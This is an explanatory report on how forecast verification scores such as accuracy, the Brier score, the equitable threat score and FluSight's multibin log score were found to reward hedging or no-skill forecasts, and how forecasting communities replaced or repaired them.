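# How forecasting communities replace flawed evaluation metrics, and what AI safety benchmarks can learn from them

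## Forecast scores and the groups that keep them

Forecast verification means comparing forecasts with what happened and scoring them. Weather services do it to see whether their forecasts are improving, identify what goes wrong, and compare forecasting systems. Public health agencies now do the same for forecasts of influenza and COVID-19. The basic tool is a score (or scoring rule), a formula that turns a forecast and an outcome into a number. "Metric" is a broader term that also covers the figures AI developers report on benchmarks, the standard tests for AI models.

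Scores can influence what forecasters predict, because forecasters learn which forecasts score well. Brier (1950), writing at the US Weather Bureau, complained in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* that a forecaster may end up "hedging" or "playing the system", since it is often easier to work out how a forecast will affect the score than to analyse the weather. Brier's standard was that a scheme should influence the forecaster "in no undesirable way". Several widely used scores in weather and epidemic forecasting have since failed that standard, and some AI safety benchmarks have a similar fault. The people responsible for the forecast scores had to decide whether to replace them and with what.

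### Kinds of forecast

A yes/no forecast states whether an event will happen, such as fog at an airport tomorrow morning. A single-value forecast gives one number, such as 14 °C or 900 hospital admissions. A probability forecast gives the chance of an event, such as a 70% chance of rain, or a whole distribution over next week's admissions. Forecasters can often convert one kind into another. For example, a weather service that estimates a 70% chance of rain can announce "rain" if its threshold is 50%.

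A yes/no forecast can turn out in only four ways, and the counts form a 2 by 2 table. The Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research, which maintains a guide to verification methods for the World Meteorological Organization (WMO), illustrates the table with an invented year of daily rain forecasts:

| | Rain observed | No rain observed | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rain forecast | 82 hits | 38 false alarms | 120 |
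| No rain forecast | 23 misses | 222 correct negatives | 245 |
| Total | 105 | 260 | 365 |

Most scores for yes/no forecasts are calculated from these four cells. Accuracy is the share of forecasts that were right, (82 + 222) / 365, or 83%. The hit rate is the share of rainy days that were correctly forecast, 82 / 105, or 78%. Two measures of false alarms have similar names. The false alarm ratio is the share of "rain" forecasts that were wrong, 38 / 120, or 32%. The false alarm rate is the share of dry days that were forecast as rainy, 38 / 260, or 15%.

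The usual scores for single-value forecasts are average absolute error and average squared error, and the choice between them changes what a forecaster should report. Suppose a forecaster assigns a 60% probability to 100 admissions and a 40% probability to 200. Reporting the mean, 140, gives the lowest expected squared error, while reporting the median, 100, gives the lowest expected absolute error. A forecaster asked for "your best number" therefore needs to know which score will be used. Jolliffe, in *Playing the score*, calls a score "consistent" when it matches the instruction, as squared error matches "forecast the mean".

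### Scores for probability forecasts

The best-known score for the probability of a yes/no event is the Brier score, the average squared gap between probability and outcome:

$$B = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i - x_i)^2$$

Here $p_i$ is the forecast probability on occasion $i$, and $x_i$ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Zero is perfect and 1 is the worst possible. A 70% forecast of rain costs 0.09 if it rains and 0.49 if it stays dry. (The 1950 version adds up the squared errors for "rain" and "no rain" separately, so it runs from 0 to 2, and its figures are twice the modern ones.)

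The log score takes the logarithm of the probability that the forecast gave to the outcome $y$ that occurred:

$$\mathrm{LogS} = \log p_y$$

The logarithmic score depends only on the probability a forecaster gave to the outcome that occurred, not on how they spread the rest. A forecaster who put 100% on that outcome gets 0, the best possible score, and one who put 0% on it gets minus infinity, so one confident mistake can ruin a season's average.

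For a quantity such as rainfall or admissions, many forecasters use the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which measures the distance between the forecast distribution and the value that occurred:

$$\mathrm{CRPS}(F, y) = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty}\bigl(F(x) - \mathbf{1}\{x \ge y\}\bigr)^2\,dx$$

$F(x)$ is the forecast probability that the value will be $x$ or less, and the second term is 0 for every $x$ below the observed value $y$ and 1 from there upwards. In effect, the formula adds up the Brier scores for whether the value will be at or below each possible threshold. If a forecast splits its probability evenly between 10 mm and 20 mm of rain, and either amount occurs, the CRPS is 0.5² × 10, or 2.5 mm. A single-value forecast of 15 mm would score 5 mm, its absolute error. As Gneiting and Raftery (2005) point out in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, the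 CRPS reduces to the absolute error when the forecast is a single value, so it can compare single-value and probability forecasts on one scale. It also gives credit for near misses, which the log score does not.

Readers have to check whether higher or lower scores are better. Gneiting and Raftery treat scores as rewards, so higher is better, but according to *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025), most later work treats them as penalties. Epidemic forecasters have used both conventions. In the formulas above, a better forecast has a higher log score but a lower CRPS.

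### Hedging and proper scores

In forecast verification, hedging means reporting a forecast that differs from what the forecaster believes in order to get a better expected score. In everyday speech the word suggests being vague to protect oneself, but a hedged forecast is often bolder than the forecaster's actual belief.

Consider a linear score, which simply rewards a forecaster with the probability given to the outcome. If you said 70% and it rained, you get 0.7; if it stayed dry, you get 0.3. This looks fair. But take a forecaster who believes that the chance of rain is 70% and who reports some number $r$. The expected reward is

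$$0.7r + 0.3(1-r) = 0.3 + 0.4r$$

which keeps rising with $r$ all the way to 1. Under the Brier score the expected penalty is

$$0.7(1-r)^2 + 0.3r^2 = (r-0.7)^2 + 0.21$$

which is smallest at exactly $r = 0.7$. In numbers, with the log score alongside:

| Reported chance of rain | Linear score (higher is better) | Brier score (lower is better) | Log score (higher is better) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
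| 50% | 0.50 | 0.25 | −0.69 |
| 70% (the honest report) | 0.58 | 0.21 | −0.61 |
| 90% | 0.66 | 0.25 | −0.76 |
| 100% | 0.70 | 0.30 | minus infinity |

A forecaster maximizes their expected linear score by claiming certainty. For example, someone who believes an event has a 30% chance does best by reporting 0%. Gneiting and Raftery show that the version of this score for continuous quantities has the same flaw, "despite its intuitive appeal".

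A score is proper if forecasters get the best expected score by reporting what they believe, and strictly proper if every other report gives a worse expected score. The Brier score and the log score are strictly proper. A score that counts a probability forecast as right whenever the outcome it rated more likely occurs is proper but not strictly proper. A forecaster who believes 70% would have the same expected score after reporting 51%, 70% or 99%.

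Bröcker and Smith (2006), in *Scoring Probabilistic Forecasts*, argue that this concern applies even when nobody is tempted to cheat or hoping to influence a forecaster, because only proper scores evaluate probability forecasts in an internally consistent way. Under the linear score, for example, a computer model that forecasts 100% whenever the true chance is 70% will rank above a model that forecasts 70%.

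### Baselines, skill and equitable scores

A raw score means little without something to compare it with, since some weather is easy to predict. Forecasters therefore use a baseline, a simple reference forecast. The common ones are climatology (the long-run average) and persistence (the last observed value). A skill score expresses a score as improvement over the baseline:

$$\text{skill} = \frac{\text{score} - \text{baseline score}}{\text{perfect score} - \text{baseline score}}$$

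A skill score of 1 is perfect, 0 is no better than the baseline, and a negative score is worse. Brier's 1950 paper lists ten actual rain forecasts that scored 0.19. It rained on three of the ten occasions, and a baseline forecast of 30% every time would have scored 0.42, so the skill score is 1 − 0.19/0.42, or 0.55.

That example has a small defect, because its 30% baseline came from the same ten occasions as the forecasts and so depends on the outcomes. *Proper Scores for Probability Forecasts Can Never Be Equitable* (Jolliffe and Stephenson, 2008) explains that a Brier skill score built this way is no longer proper, although the problem shrinks as the number of forecasts grows. A baseline from separate long-term records avoids it.

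An equitable score gives all random and constant forecasts the same expected value, on the reasoning that forecasts with no skill should score the same. For yes/no forecasts, the Peirce skill score (hit rate minus false alarm rate) has this property. Forecasting "rain" every day scores 1 − 1 = 0, forecasting "no rain" every day scores 0 − 0 = 0, and tossing a coin scores 0.5 − 0.5 = 0 on average. The forecasts in the rain table score 0.63. Accuracy is not equitable, since forecasting "no rain" every day that year would have been right 71% of the time and forecasting "rain" every day 29%.

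Jolliffe and Stephenson proved that no score for probability forecasts can be both proper and equitable if it averages a separate result for each forecast. Take someone who knows only that it rains on 30% of days, and who therefore believes 30% every morning. A strictly proper score has to give a constant forecast of 30% a better expected value than a constant forecast of 50% (the Brier score, where lower is better, gives them 0.21 and 0.25), but an equitable score has to give both the same value. Jolliffe and Stephenson conclude that propriety matters more for probability forecasts, while equitability remains highly relevant for yes/no forecasts. They also point out that if unskilled forecasts can differ in score, a forecasting system may show negative skill against one of them and positive skill against another, so a claim that the system has skill is incomplete unless it names the baseline.

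### The institutions

The WMO is the United Nations agency for weather, climate and water. Its verification working group, set up in 2003, writes guidance that national weather services use. The US National Weather Service, which succeeded Brier's Weather Bureau, takes the definitions in its verification instruction from the group's website and from a 1993 essay by Allan Murphy, a pioneer of forecast verification.

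The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) is an intergovernmental organisation that runs a global forecasting model for the weather services of its member states. It publishes a few headline scores to track its progress. It also issues recommendations to its members on how to verify local forecasts, and revised them in 2003 after an advisory committee asked for a review.

The longest-running example in epidemic forecasting is FluSight, a competition to predict the influenza season that the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) started in 2013. Teams from universities, companies and government agencies submit forecasts every week during the season, and CDC formally evaluates them afterward. In one week of November 2026, CDC counted 46 eligible forecasts from 36 groups (*Forecasts of Flu Hospital Admissions*, 2026). Until its 2018/19 edition, FluSight used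 the multibin log score, which also counts the probability placed near the outcome (Bracher, Ray and colleagues, *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format*, 2021). It now uses the weighted interval score (WIS), an approximation of the CRPS.

FluSight also shows why baselines matter. Its baseline forecast carries the latest weekly number of hospital admissions forward, with some uncertainty around it. CDC's *FluSight 2023-2024 Evaluation* compared 28 models with that baseline, and nine did worse.

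FluSight became a pattern for other forecast hubs, shared projects in which many teams submit forecasts in one format. In *Coordinating collaborative infectious disease modeling projects with the hubverse*, Kerr, Borchering and colleagues (2025) trace the development from FluSight to the US COVID-19 Forecast Hub, which opened in April 2020, and to the hubverse, a common set of software and data standards for running hubs. Kim, Shandross and colleagues (2026) report in *modelimportance* that more than 90 research groups contributed models to the COVID-19 hub. They counted 31 hubs in March 2026, some of them for model development or training. Teams can see from a hub's scores how they rank, and organisers can use the scores to help choose which models to combine into a joint forecast.

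### Flawed and incomplete metrics

In this report, a metric is "flawed after adoption" if it is in official or common use and someone then shows that it favours behaviour its users do not want. The hit rate, used alone, is a simple example. It is 78% in the rain table, but a forecaster could raise it to 100% by forecasting rain every day, even though accuracy would fall from 83% to 29%.

An incomplete metric leaves out some aspect of forecast quality but doesn't reward anyone for getting it wrong. Weather centres often use the anomaly correlation, which measures how closely forecast departures from the long-term average correlate with the observed ones. The centred version gives a model that is 5 °C too warm everywhere the same score as an otherwise identical model without that error. This is a serious omission, but adding 5 °C doesn't improve the score, and publishing the average error next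 to it fills the gap. Any single number is incomplete in this sense, since Murphy distinguished nine attributes of forecast quality, including bias, reliability and sharpness.

Which description fits depends partly on how people use the number. The Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research advises reading the hit rate together with the false alarm ratio, which makes it easy to spot a forecaster who always predicts rain. Whether a behaviour is unwanted also depends on the user. When missing an event has serious consequences, as with fog at an airport, the group accepts in its guide that deliberately forecasting the event too often may be justified, and suggests that the hit rate may then be more useful than a squared-error score. So a critic of a metric needs to show that some behaviour raises the score, and also give a reason to think that this behaviour would leave the people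 who rely on the forecasts worse off.

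## Testing a score with forecasts that have no skill

A simple way to check a metric is to score forecasts that require no knowledge of the weather, such as saying "no rain" every day or tossing a coin. If these forecasts score well, or if some score better than others, the metric is rewarding something other than skill. The check needs only a little arithmetic. Critics used it in 1884 on a set of tornado forecasts, and people have used it to find faults in scores ever since.

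### Finley's tornado forecasts

John Finley was a sergeant in the US Army Signal Corps, which then issued the country's weather forecasts. From March to May 1884 he stated twice a day, for each of 18 districts in the central and eastern United States, whether conditions favoured a tornado in the hours ahead. He published the results in July. Added together, they come to 2,803 forecasts:

| | Tornado observed | No tornado observed | Total |
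| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tornado forecast | 28 hits | 72 false alarms | 100 |
| No tornado forecast | 23 misses | 2,680 correct negatives | 2,703 |
| Total | 51 | 2,752 | 2,803 |

Finley reported that 2,708 of these 2,803 forecasts were correct, an accuracy of 96.6%, and that some districts reached 100% for all three months, according to CAWCR's *Finley (1884) Tornado Forecasts*, a teaching page from an Australian weather research centre. But always forecasting "no tornado" would have been correct 2,752 times, or 98.2%. Finley correctly forecast 28 tornadoes, yet his accuracy was lower than that of someone who forecast none.

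A month later, *Science* printed a letter signed only "G", which said that an "ignoramus in tornado studies can predict no tornadoes for a whole season" and still average 95% (quoted in Beh, 2024, *Looking Into the i of the Storm*). Beh suspects that "G" was the geologist Grove Karl Gilbert, who published a reply under his own name in September. The philosopher and logician Charles Sanders Peirce followed in November, and the mathematician Myrick Doolittle soon after. Gilbert's, Peirce's and Doolittle's papers all appeared within six months of Finley's, and each introduced at least one new measure (Murphy, 1996, *The Finley Affair*).

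In a passage reproduced by Halbert (2021) in *Library Series*, Gilbert praises Finley's progress before explaining that Finley was wrong to count forecasts of a rare event and forecasts of its absence as equally difficult.

### What Gilbert and Peirce corrected

Gilbert first left out the correct negatives, which make up 96% of Finley's table. His "ratio of verification" divides the hits by all the occasions on which a tornado was forecast or observed:

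$$\frac{\text{hits}}{\text{hits} + \text{false alarms} + \text{misses}} = \frac{28}{123} = 0.228$$

He saw that this was still unsatisfactory, because the ratio depends on how common the event is. If "no tornado" is treated as the event, the same forecasts score 0.966. So he also removed the hits that luck would produce. Had Finley scattered his 100 tornado forecasts at random over the 2,803 occasions, he could have expected 100 × 51 / 2,803, or about 1.82 hits. Gilbert subtracted these from the top and the bottom to get the "ratio of success":

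$$\frac{28 - 1.82}{123 - 1.82} = 0.216$$

This gives 0.216 whichever event is counted. The correction is small for tornadoes because lucky hits are rare, but it is much larger for common events. In the invented year of rain forecasts from the previous section, it lowers the ratio from 0.57 to 0.44.

Peirce started from a different idea. He imagined that an infallible witness had answered some share $i$ of the questions, and that an ignorant witness had answered the rest, saying "tornado" with some fixed probability $j$ regardless of the weather. Then

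$$\text{hit rate} = i + (1-i)j, \qquad \text{false alarm rate} = (1-i)j$$

and subtracting the second from the first leaves $i$. Finley's hit rate was 28/51 and his false alarm rate 72/2,752, so Peirce's measure is 0.549 − 0.026 = 0.523. In effect, about half of Finley's answers came from the infallible witness. The subtraction takes away what a forecaster could gain in hit rate just by forecasting the event more often. This is the Peirce skill score of the previous section.

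*Use of the "Odds Ratio" for Diagnosing Forecast Skill* (Stephenson, 2000) provides a further comparison. Suppose Finley had tossed a coin after each tornado forecast and withdrawn the forecast on tails. This would have discarded information and left him with about 14 hits, 37 false alarms, 37 misses and 2,715 correct negatives.

| Forecasts | Accuracy | Gilbert's ratio of success | Peirce's measure |
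| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Finley's | 96.6% | 0.216 | 0.523 |
| Finley's, with about half the tornado forecasts withdrawn at random | 97.4% | 0.150 | 0.261 |
| Always "no tornado" | 98.2% | 0 | 0 |
| Always "tornado" | 1.8% | 0 | 0 |

Accuracy goes up as Finley's forecasts are degraded and then replaced by a constant "no tornado". Both new measures go down, and both give zero to a constant forecast, whether it is "tornado" or "no tornado".

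Later forecasters mostly forgot where these measures came from. Gilbert's first ratio reappeared as the threat score in 1949 and the critical success index in 1975. Peirce's measure reappeared, slightly altered, as Kuipers's performance index in the Netherlands in the 1950s, and as the true skill statistic in the United States in 1987. Medical researchers know it as Youden's J, which dates from 1950. Doolittle corrected accuracy for chance in 1888 and got 0.355 for Finley's forecasts, but thought the result had no scientific value. Meteorologists now call the same formula the Heidke skill score, after a 1926 paper. Murphy, an authority on the subject, admitted that he had not known of Doolittle's version until he wrote his history.

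### Why the "equitable threat score" is not equitable

Gilbert's ratio of success got its best-known name, the equitable threat score (ETS), in the early 1990s. The name refers to equitability. The definition that Lev Gandin and Allan Murphy published in 1992 has two requirements, and the previous section gave only the first:

1. All random forecasts, including constant ones, get the same expected score.
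2. The score is a weighted sum of the four cells of the table, and the weights depend on nothing in the table except how common the event is.

The first requirement is that a score pass the no-skill check exactly. The main argument for this, from *Equitability revisited* (Hogan, Ferro and colleagues, 2010), is that a score that fails the check will sometimes rank a random forecaster above a skilled one. Gilbert's uncorrected ratio does this. Suppose it rains on 30 days out of 100, and a cautious forecaster announces rain on ten days and is right on eight of them. The ratio is 8/32, or 0.25. Someone who announces rain every day gets 30/100, or 0.30, so the cautious forecaster could score higher by doing the same.

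Hogan and colleagues find the second requirement harder to justify, and suspect that Gandin and Murphy may have added it only to make the mathematics manageable. Only Peirce's measure and rescaled versions of it meet both requirements. Hogan and colleagues drop the second, partly because scores that are weighted sums tend towards a meaningless constant as events become rarer. The Heidke skill score then qualifies too, but the ETS still doesn't, because it also fails the first requirement.

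A reviewer told Hogan and colleagues that Fedor Mesinger had introduced the name at the US National Meteorological Center in 1991, after a seminar by Gandin but before Gandin and Murphy had published their full definition. When Mesinger and a colleague used the term in print in 1992, they quoted Gandin and Murphy's complaint that many scores favour some constant forecasts over others. Gilbert's ratio of success does not have that fault, as the zeros in the table above show. But nobody had checked the other half of the requirement, on random forecasts that mix "yes" and "no".

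To check it, Hogan and colleagues list every table that a random forecaster could produce, score each one, and average the scores according to how likely each table is. If the event happens on $m$ of $n$ occasions and the forecaster picks $k$ occasions at random for a "yes", the chance of exactly $a$ hits is

$$P(a) = \frac{\binom{m}{a}\binom{n-m}{k-a}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

One of their examples has four occasions. Say it rains on two days out of four and the forecaster picks two days at random for "rain". There are six possible pairs of days. One pair gives two hits, four give one hit, and one gives none:

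| Hits | Probability | ETS | Peirce skill score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 1/6 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 4/6 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1/6 | −1/3 | −1 |
| Average | | 1/9 | 0 |

Random forecasts that choose exactly two days average 1/9 on the ETS, while a constant forecast gets 0. The first hit raises the ETS by 1/3 and the second raises it by 1, so a lucky forecast raises the average more than an unlucky one lowers it. The Peirce skill score rises by the same amount with each hit, so lucky and unlucky forecasts cancel out. If the forecaster instead tosses a coin every day, the average ETS is still above 0, at 0.075.

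Earlier writers had probably missed this because they took a shortcut. They worked out the average table for a random forecaster (here one hit, one false alarm, one miss and one correct negative), scored that table, and got zero. The shortcut is valid only when the score is a weighted sum of the cells. Otherwise, the score of the average table can differ from the average of the individual tables' scores.

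The flaw matters little in practice. The expected ETS of random forecasts is always positive, but it falls below 0.01 once there are more than about 30 forecasts, and for a set the size of Finley's it is 0.0001. Hogan and colleagues call such a score "asymptotically equitable" because it becomes equitable only as the number of forecasts grows without limit. They advised meteorologists to call it the "Gilbert skill score" instead, but weather services went on using the ETS.

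Two other measures did much worse. The odds ratio skill score multiplies hits by correct negatives and false alarms by misses, then divides the difference between the two products by their sum. The symmetric extreme dependency score uses logarithms to stay informative when events are rare. With 1,000 forecasts of an event that happens 2% of the time, a forecaster who says "yes" at random 2% of the time averages around −0.5 on these scores, when the average should be zero. This forecaster gets only 0.4 hits on average, and about two times in three gets none, which earns the worst possible odds ratio skill score of −1. The average comes within 0.01 of zero only above 25,000 forecasts. On a smaller sample, a forecaster with a little real skill could therefore average less than zero, and could do better on the symmetric extreme dependency score by forecasting the event every time, which earns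 exactly 0.

Two of the four authors had worked on the scores being tested. Stephenson had proposed the odds ratio skill score for weather forecasts and described it as equitable, and Hogan had helped to propose the other score in 2009. As a rule of thumb, the four suggest treating these two scores as equitable only when random forecasting would be expected to produce at least ten hits. Finley's data fall well short, with 1.82 expected hits.

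They also offer a repair, which is to put the score into the skill score formula from the previous section, with its average for random forecasts as the baseline. This works for any score if that average and the score's maximum are both finite. In the four-day example, it changes the ETS values from 1, 0 and −1/3 to 1, −1/8 and −1/2, which average zero over random forecasts. Finley's ETS stays at 0.216 to three decimal places.

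### Skill created by pooling

A score can rate forecasts with no skill above zero when locations are pooled, even if it correctly rates them zero at each location. Hamill and Juras (2006), in *Measuring forecast skill*, imagine a planet with two small islands where nobody can do better than draw a forecast at random from the island's own long-term climate. They simulated 40,000 days of temperatures and forecasts per island, and scored forecasts of whether the temperature would be above zero. When the islands had identical climates, the scores were zero, as they should be. As one island became warmer and the other colder, the pooled scores rose, although the forecasts were as random as before.

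Rain makes the arithmetic simpler. Suppose it rains on 90% of days on one island and 10% on the other, and forecasters on each island announce rain at random at the local rate. Over 100 days on each, the expected results are:

| | Hits | False alarms | Misses | Correct negatives | Peirce skill score | ETS |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wet island | 81 | 9 | 9 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Dry island | 1 | 9 | 9 | 81 | 0 | 0 |
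| Both together | 82 | 18 | 18 | 82 | 0.64 | 0.47 |

Pooling the data from both islands gives the forecasters credit for one island being wetter than the other. This inflates even the Peirce skill score, which meets both of Gandin and Murphy's requirements, because the fault is in how the table was put together. The problem is related to Simpson's paradox, where a pattern in combined data differs from the pattern in each part. It also affects scores for probability forecasts. In Hamill and Juras's simulation, the Brier skill score rose along with the ETS because its baseline was a single average climate for both islands.

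This matters because US forecasters commonly calculated the ETS from one table covering many days and the whole country. Hamill and Juras calculated it this way for forecasts of more than 5 mm of rain or snow in a day, for January and February from 1979 to 2003, and got 0.415. When they divided places into six groups by how often such amounts fall and averaged the groups' scores, they got about 0.28.

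False skill explains only part of that gap. Pooling also gives more weight to places where the event is common, and in these data those places tended to have better forecasts. Hamill and Juras show this weighting effect with another pair of islands. One had an ETS of about zero and the other 0.53, but the pooled score was 0.50 because the second island supplied more than 98% of the hits. An average of 0.28 and a pooled score of 0.415 may both be calculated correctly, but someone who reads 0.415 as the skill to expect at a typical place will be misled. False skill can also hide real differences between models, since two that both get a large bonus from the climate will look more alike than they are.

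One remedy is to score places with similar climates separately and then average the scores, but this leaves fewer forecasts in each group, which makes the scores noisier. Another is to redefine the event relative to the local climate, such as "warmer than this island's median", so that it is equally common everywhere, but the new event may no longer be the one that users care about. Hamill and Juras also recommend checking, before using any metric, that forecasts drawn from climatology get the no-skill score on the data being used.

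Part of this had come up in the argument over Finley. Tornadoes are much more common in some of his districts than in others, and George Curtis of the Signal Service insisted in 1887 that the number of lucky hits "must be computed for each district separately" (quoted in Beh).

### Faults that random forecasts do not reveal

The no-skill check can show that a score is faulty, but passing it is only weak evidence that the score is sound. The result depends on which unskilled forecasts people think to try, as the history of the ETS shows. The check also doesn't test how the score treats skilled forecasters. Hogan and colleagues point out that an equitable score stops a random forecaster from gaining by changing some forecasts from "no" to "yes", but may not stop a skilled one.

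The Peirce skill score is a good example. In Finley's data each extra hit adds 1/51 to the score and each extra false alarm takes off 1/2,752, so one hit pays for almost 54 false alarms. Stephenson calls this near-indifference to false alarms a weakness of the score. If the chance of a tornado is $p$, forecasting one raises the expected score whenever

$$\frac{p}{51} > \frac{1-p}{2752}$$

which works out as any chance above 1.8%, the average frequency of tornadoes in the data. A forecaster who has been told to forecast a tornado only when it is more likely than not would gain by ignoring the instruction.

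Suppose Finley had issued 540 more tornado forecasts and caught 11 more tornadoes with them. He would have had 39 hits and 601 false alarms, so 94% of his tornado forecasts would have been wrong. His Peirce skill score would have risen from 0.523 to 0.546, while Gilbert's ratio of success would have dropped from 0.216 to 0.043. Both measures give zero to constant forecasts, and at this sample size both give practically zero to random ones, so we can't use the no-skill check to decide which measure scores the extra warnings properly. That depends on what the warnings are for. Stephenson notes that missing a tornado generally does more damage than a false alarm, but that people stop listening after too many false alarms. He also notes that a forecast can have skill without being useful to any particular user.

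To test whether a score pushes forecasters towards such behaviour, we have to start with a forecaster who knows something and ask which report would get the best score. The dispute over Finley's forecasts ran until 1893, and Murphy found no sign that anyone in it had considered how a score might affect the decision to forecast a tornado. The earliest discussion of this that he cites is Brier's, in 1950.

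## Testing whether honest forecasts score best: the FluSight case

The second check is whether a forecaster can expect to gain by hedging. A score that allows this is improper.

Honest forecasts did not always score best under FluSight's multibin log score. The score began as a small change to the log score, and the challenge used it for several years. At least a dozen scientific papers had also adopted it by the time Bracher (2019) described the flaw in *An extended note on the multibin logarithmic score*, which expands a short letter he published the same year in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*.

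### Why FluSight counted near misses

In the years when CDC used this score, teams forecast seven quantities every week. Four were the share of outpatient visits for influenza-like illness one, two, three and four weeks after the latest published figure. The others were the week the season would begin, the week it would peak, and the share of visits at the peak. For each quantity, a team divided its probability among bins, which were single weeks for the timing questions and ranges of percentages for illness levels.

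In 2014/15, FluSight used the ordinary log score. According to *Results from the second year of a collaborative effort to forecast influenza*, by Biggerstaff, Johansson and colleagues, CDC and the teams had chosen the metrics together before the season. The illness bins were one percentage point wide, and that season peaked at 5.99% of visits, just inside the bin from 5% to 6%. A forecaster who had put all their probability on the next bin up would have got the worst possible score for missing by a hundredth of a percentage point.

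CDC also revises its weekly figures after publication because some clinics report late, and it scores forecasts against the values available in the summer. A revision can therefore move the outcome into a different bin long after teams have submitted their forecasts.

The 2015/16 challenge was the first to give credit for probability in neighbouring bins. *Collaborative efforts to forecast seasonal influenza in the United States, 2015–2016* (McGowan, Biggerstaff and colleagues, 2019) explains that the aim was to reduce the effect of these revisions on the scores. The new rules halved the width of the illness bins and added the probabilities in the bins on either side to that of the correct bin before taking the logarithm.

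CDC's *Forecast Evaluation*, a page of scoring rules, gives the example of a team that puts 20% on the season starting in week 44, 30% on week 45 and 10% on week 46. If the season starts in week 45, the multibin score is ln(0.2 + 0.3 + 0.1), or −0.51, whereas the ordinary log score would be ln(0.3), or −1.20. To see how multibin scoring helps with revisions, suppose the team also put 10% on week 47, and late reports move the start to week 46. The ordinary score drops to −2.30, but the multibin score drops only to ln(0.5), or −0.69.

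Later editions used finer bins and counted more of them. The general formula is

$$\mathrm{MBlogS}(F, y) = \log\left(\sum_{i=-d}^{d} p_{y+i}\right)$$

where $p_{y+i}$ is the probability given to the bin $i$ places from the observed one, and $d$ is the number of bins that count on each side.

| Season | Width of illness bins | Illness bins counted | Total range counted | Weeks counted for timing |
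| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2014/15 | 1 point | 1 | 1 point | 1 |
| 2015/16 | 0.5 points | 3 | 1.5 points | 3 |
| 2018/19 | 0.1 points | 11 ($d = 5$) | 1.1 points | 3 ($d = 1$) |

Supporters also thought the tolerance suited the people who would use the forecasts. The biostatistician Nicholas Reich and his colleagues wrote in an earlier paper, which Bracher quotes, that the score measured "accuracy of practical significance". A health department is unlikely to act differently if 3.2% of visits are for influenza-like illness rather than 3.1%.

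Comparing the models with a simple baseline did not reveal a problem. In 2015/16, nine of the 14 beat a forecast based on past seasons when predicting national illness levels one week ahead.

### Why a sharper forecast scores better

Bracher's proof uses a blurred copy of the forecast. In the copy, which he calls $\tilde F$, each bin gets the average of its own probability and those of its $d$ neighbours on each side:

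$$\tilde p_t = \frac{1}{2d+1}\sum_{i=-d}^{d} p_{t+i}$$

The multibin score adds up the same probabilities but doesn't divide by $2d+1$. It therefore equals the ordinary log score of the blurred copy plus a constant:

$$\mathrm{MBlogS}(F, y) = \mathrm{LogS}(\tilde F, y) + \log(2d+1)$$

The constant is 1.10 for timing and 2.40 for illness levels, whatever the team submits. So FluSight was in effect blurring every forecast and then giving it the ordinary log score. Because that score is strictly proper, a team does best when the blurred version matches what it believes. An honest forecast is too wide after blurring. The team should instead submit something narrower, which the blurring will widen into its real belief, or as close to it as possible. (The proof needs the $d$ bins at each end of the scale to be empty, so that no probability is lost off the edge. Adding empty bins takes care of this.)

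In Bracher's first example, a forecaster is sure that the season will peak in week 3, 4 or 5 and thinks each equally likely. An honest report puts one third on each. If the peak comes in week 4, all three weeks count and the score is log 1, or 0. If it comes in week 3, the probability on week 5 is too far away to count, so the score is log(2/3), and the same happens in reverse for week 5. The expected score is

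$$\tfrac{1}{3}\log\tfrac{2}{3} + \tfrac{1}{3}\log 1 + \tfrac{1}{3}\log\tfrac{2}{3} = -0.270$$

Now suppose the forecaster claims to be certain of week 4. Week 4 is within one week of all three possible outcomes, so the score is 0 every time. The forecaster risks nothing by making this false claim, because it scores better than the honest forecast in two cases and the same in the third.

In another example, the forecaster thinks week 4 is the most likely peak but also gives some chance to the two weeks on either side of it. The best report has two peaks and puts nothing on week 4:

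| Week of the peak | What the forecaster believes | Probability counted if honest | Best report | Probability counted for best report |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 1/6 | 1/3 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 3 | 1/6 | 2/3 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 4 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 1/6 | 2/3 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 6 | 1/6 | 1/3 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Expected score | | −0.637 | | −0.462 |

If the peak comes in week 4, this report gets full marks even though it gave week 4 zero probability, because the probability it placed on weeks 3 and 5 also counts. The honest report would score better if the peak came in week 3 or 5, but the hedged report scores better on average.

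The report with the highest expected score can also favor a different week from the one the forecaster thinks most likely. In Bracher's last example, a forecaster gives week 2 a 60% chance of being the peak and week 3 a 20% chance, with smaller chances for weeks 4 to 6. The best report puts about 91% on week 3 and 9% on week 5, which raises the expected score from −0.417 for the honest report to −0.256. A health department reading it would conclude that week 3 was nearly certain to be the peak, though the forecaster gave it only a 20% chance.

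### The Los Alamos forecasts

To see whether this would matter in practice, Bracher used real forecasts from Los Alamos National Laboratory, whose team had done well in FluSight over several years. He treated each of its national forecasts for the 2016/17 season as the team's true belief, then calculated the report that would have the best expected multibin score under that belief, without using any knowledge of what happened later. He then scored the original and altered forecasts against the season's data.

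The altered forecasts had better average log scores for all seven quantities. The last two columns show the exponential of each average, which is the "skill" that CDC reported and runs from 0 to 1.

| Quantity | Original score | Altered score | Original skill | Altered skill |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Illness level, 1 week ahead | −0.30 | −0.19 | 0.74 | 0.83 |
| Illness level, 2 weeks ahead | −0.81 | −0.75 | 0.44 | 0.47 |
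| Illness level, 3 weeks ahead | −0.85 | −0.78 | 0.43 | 0.46 |
| Illness level, 4 weeks ahead | −0.89 | −0.84 | 0.41 | 0.43 |
| Week the season starts | −0.39 | −0.33 | 0.68 | 0.72 |
| Week of the peak | −0.48 | −0.43 | 0.62 | 0.65 |
| Illness level at the peak | −0.62 | −0.59 | 0.54 | 0.55 |

Gains of this size could change a ranking. In the 2015/16 challenge, which used an earlier version of the score, the three best models for forecasting national illness levels one week ahead had skills of 0.89, 0.88 and 0.85.

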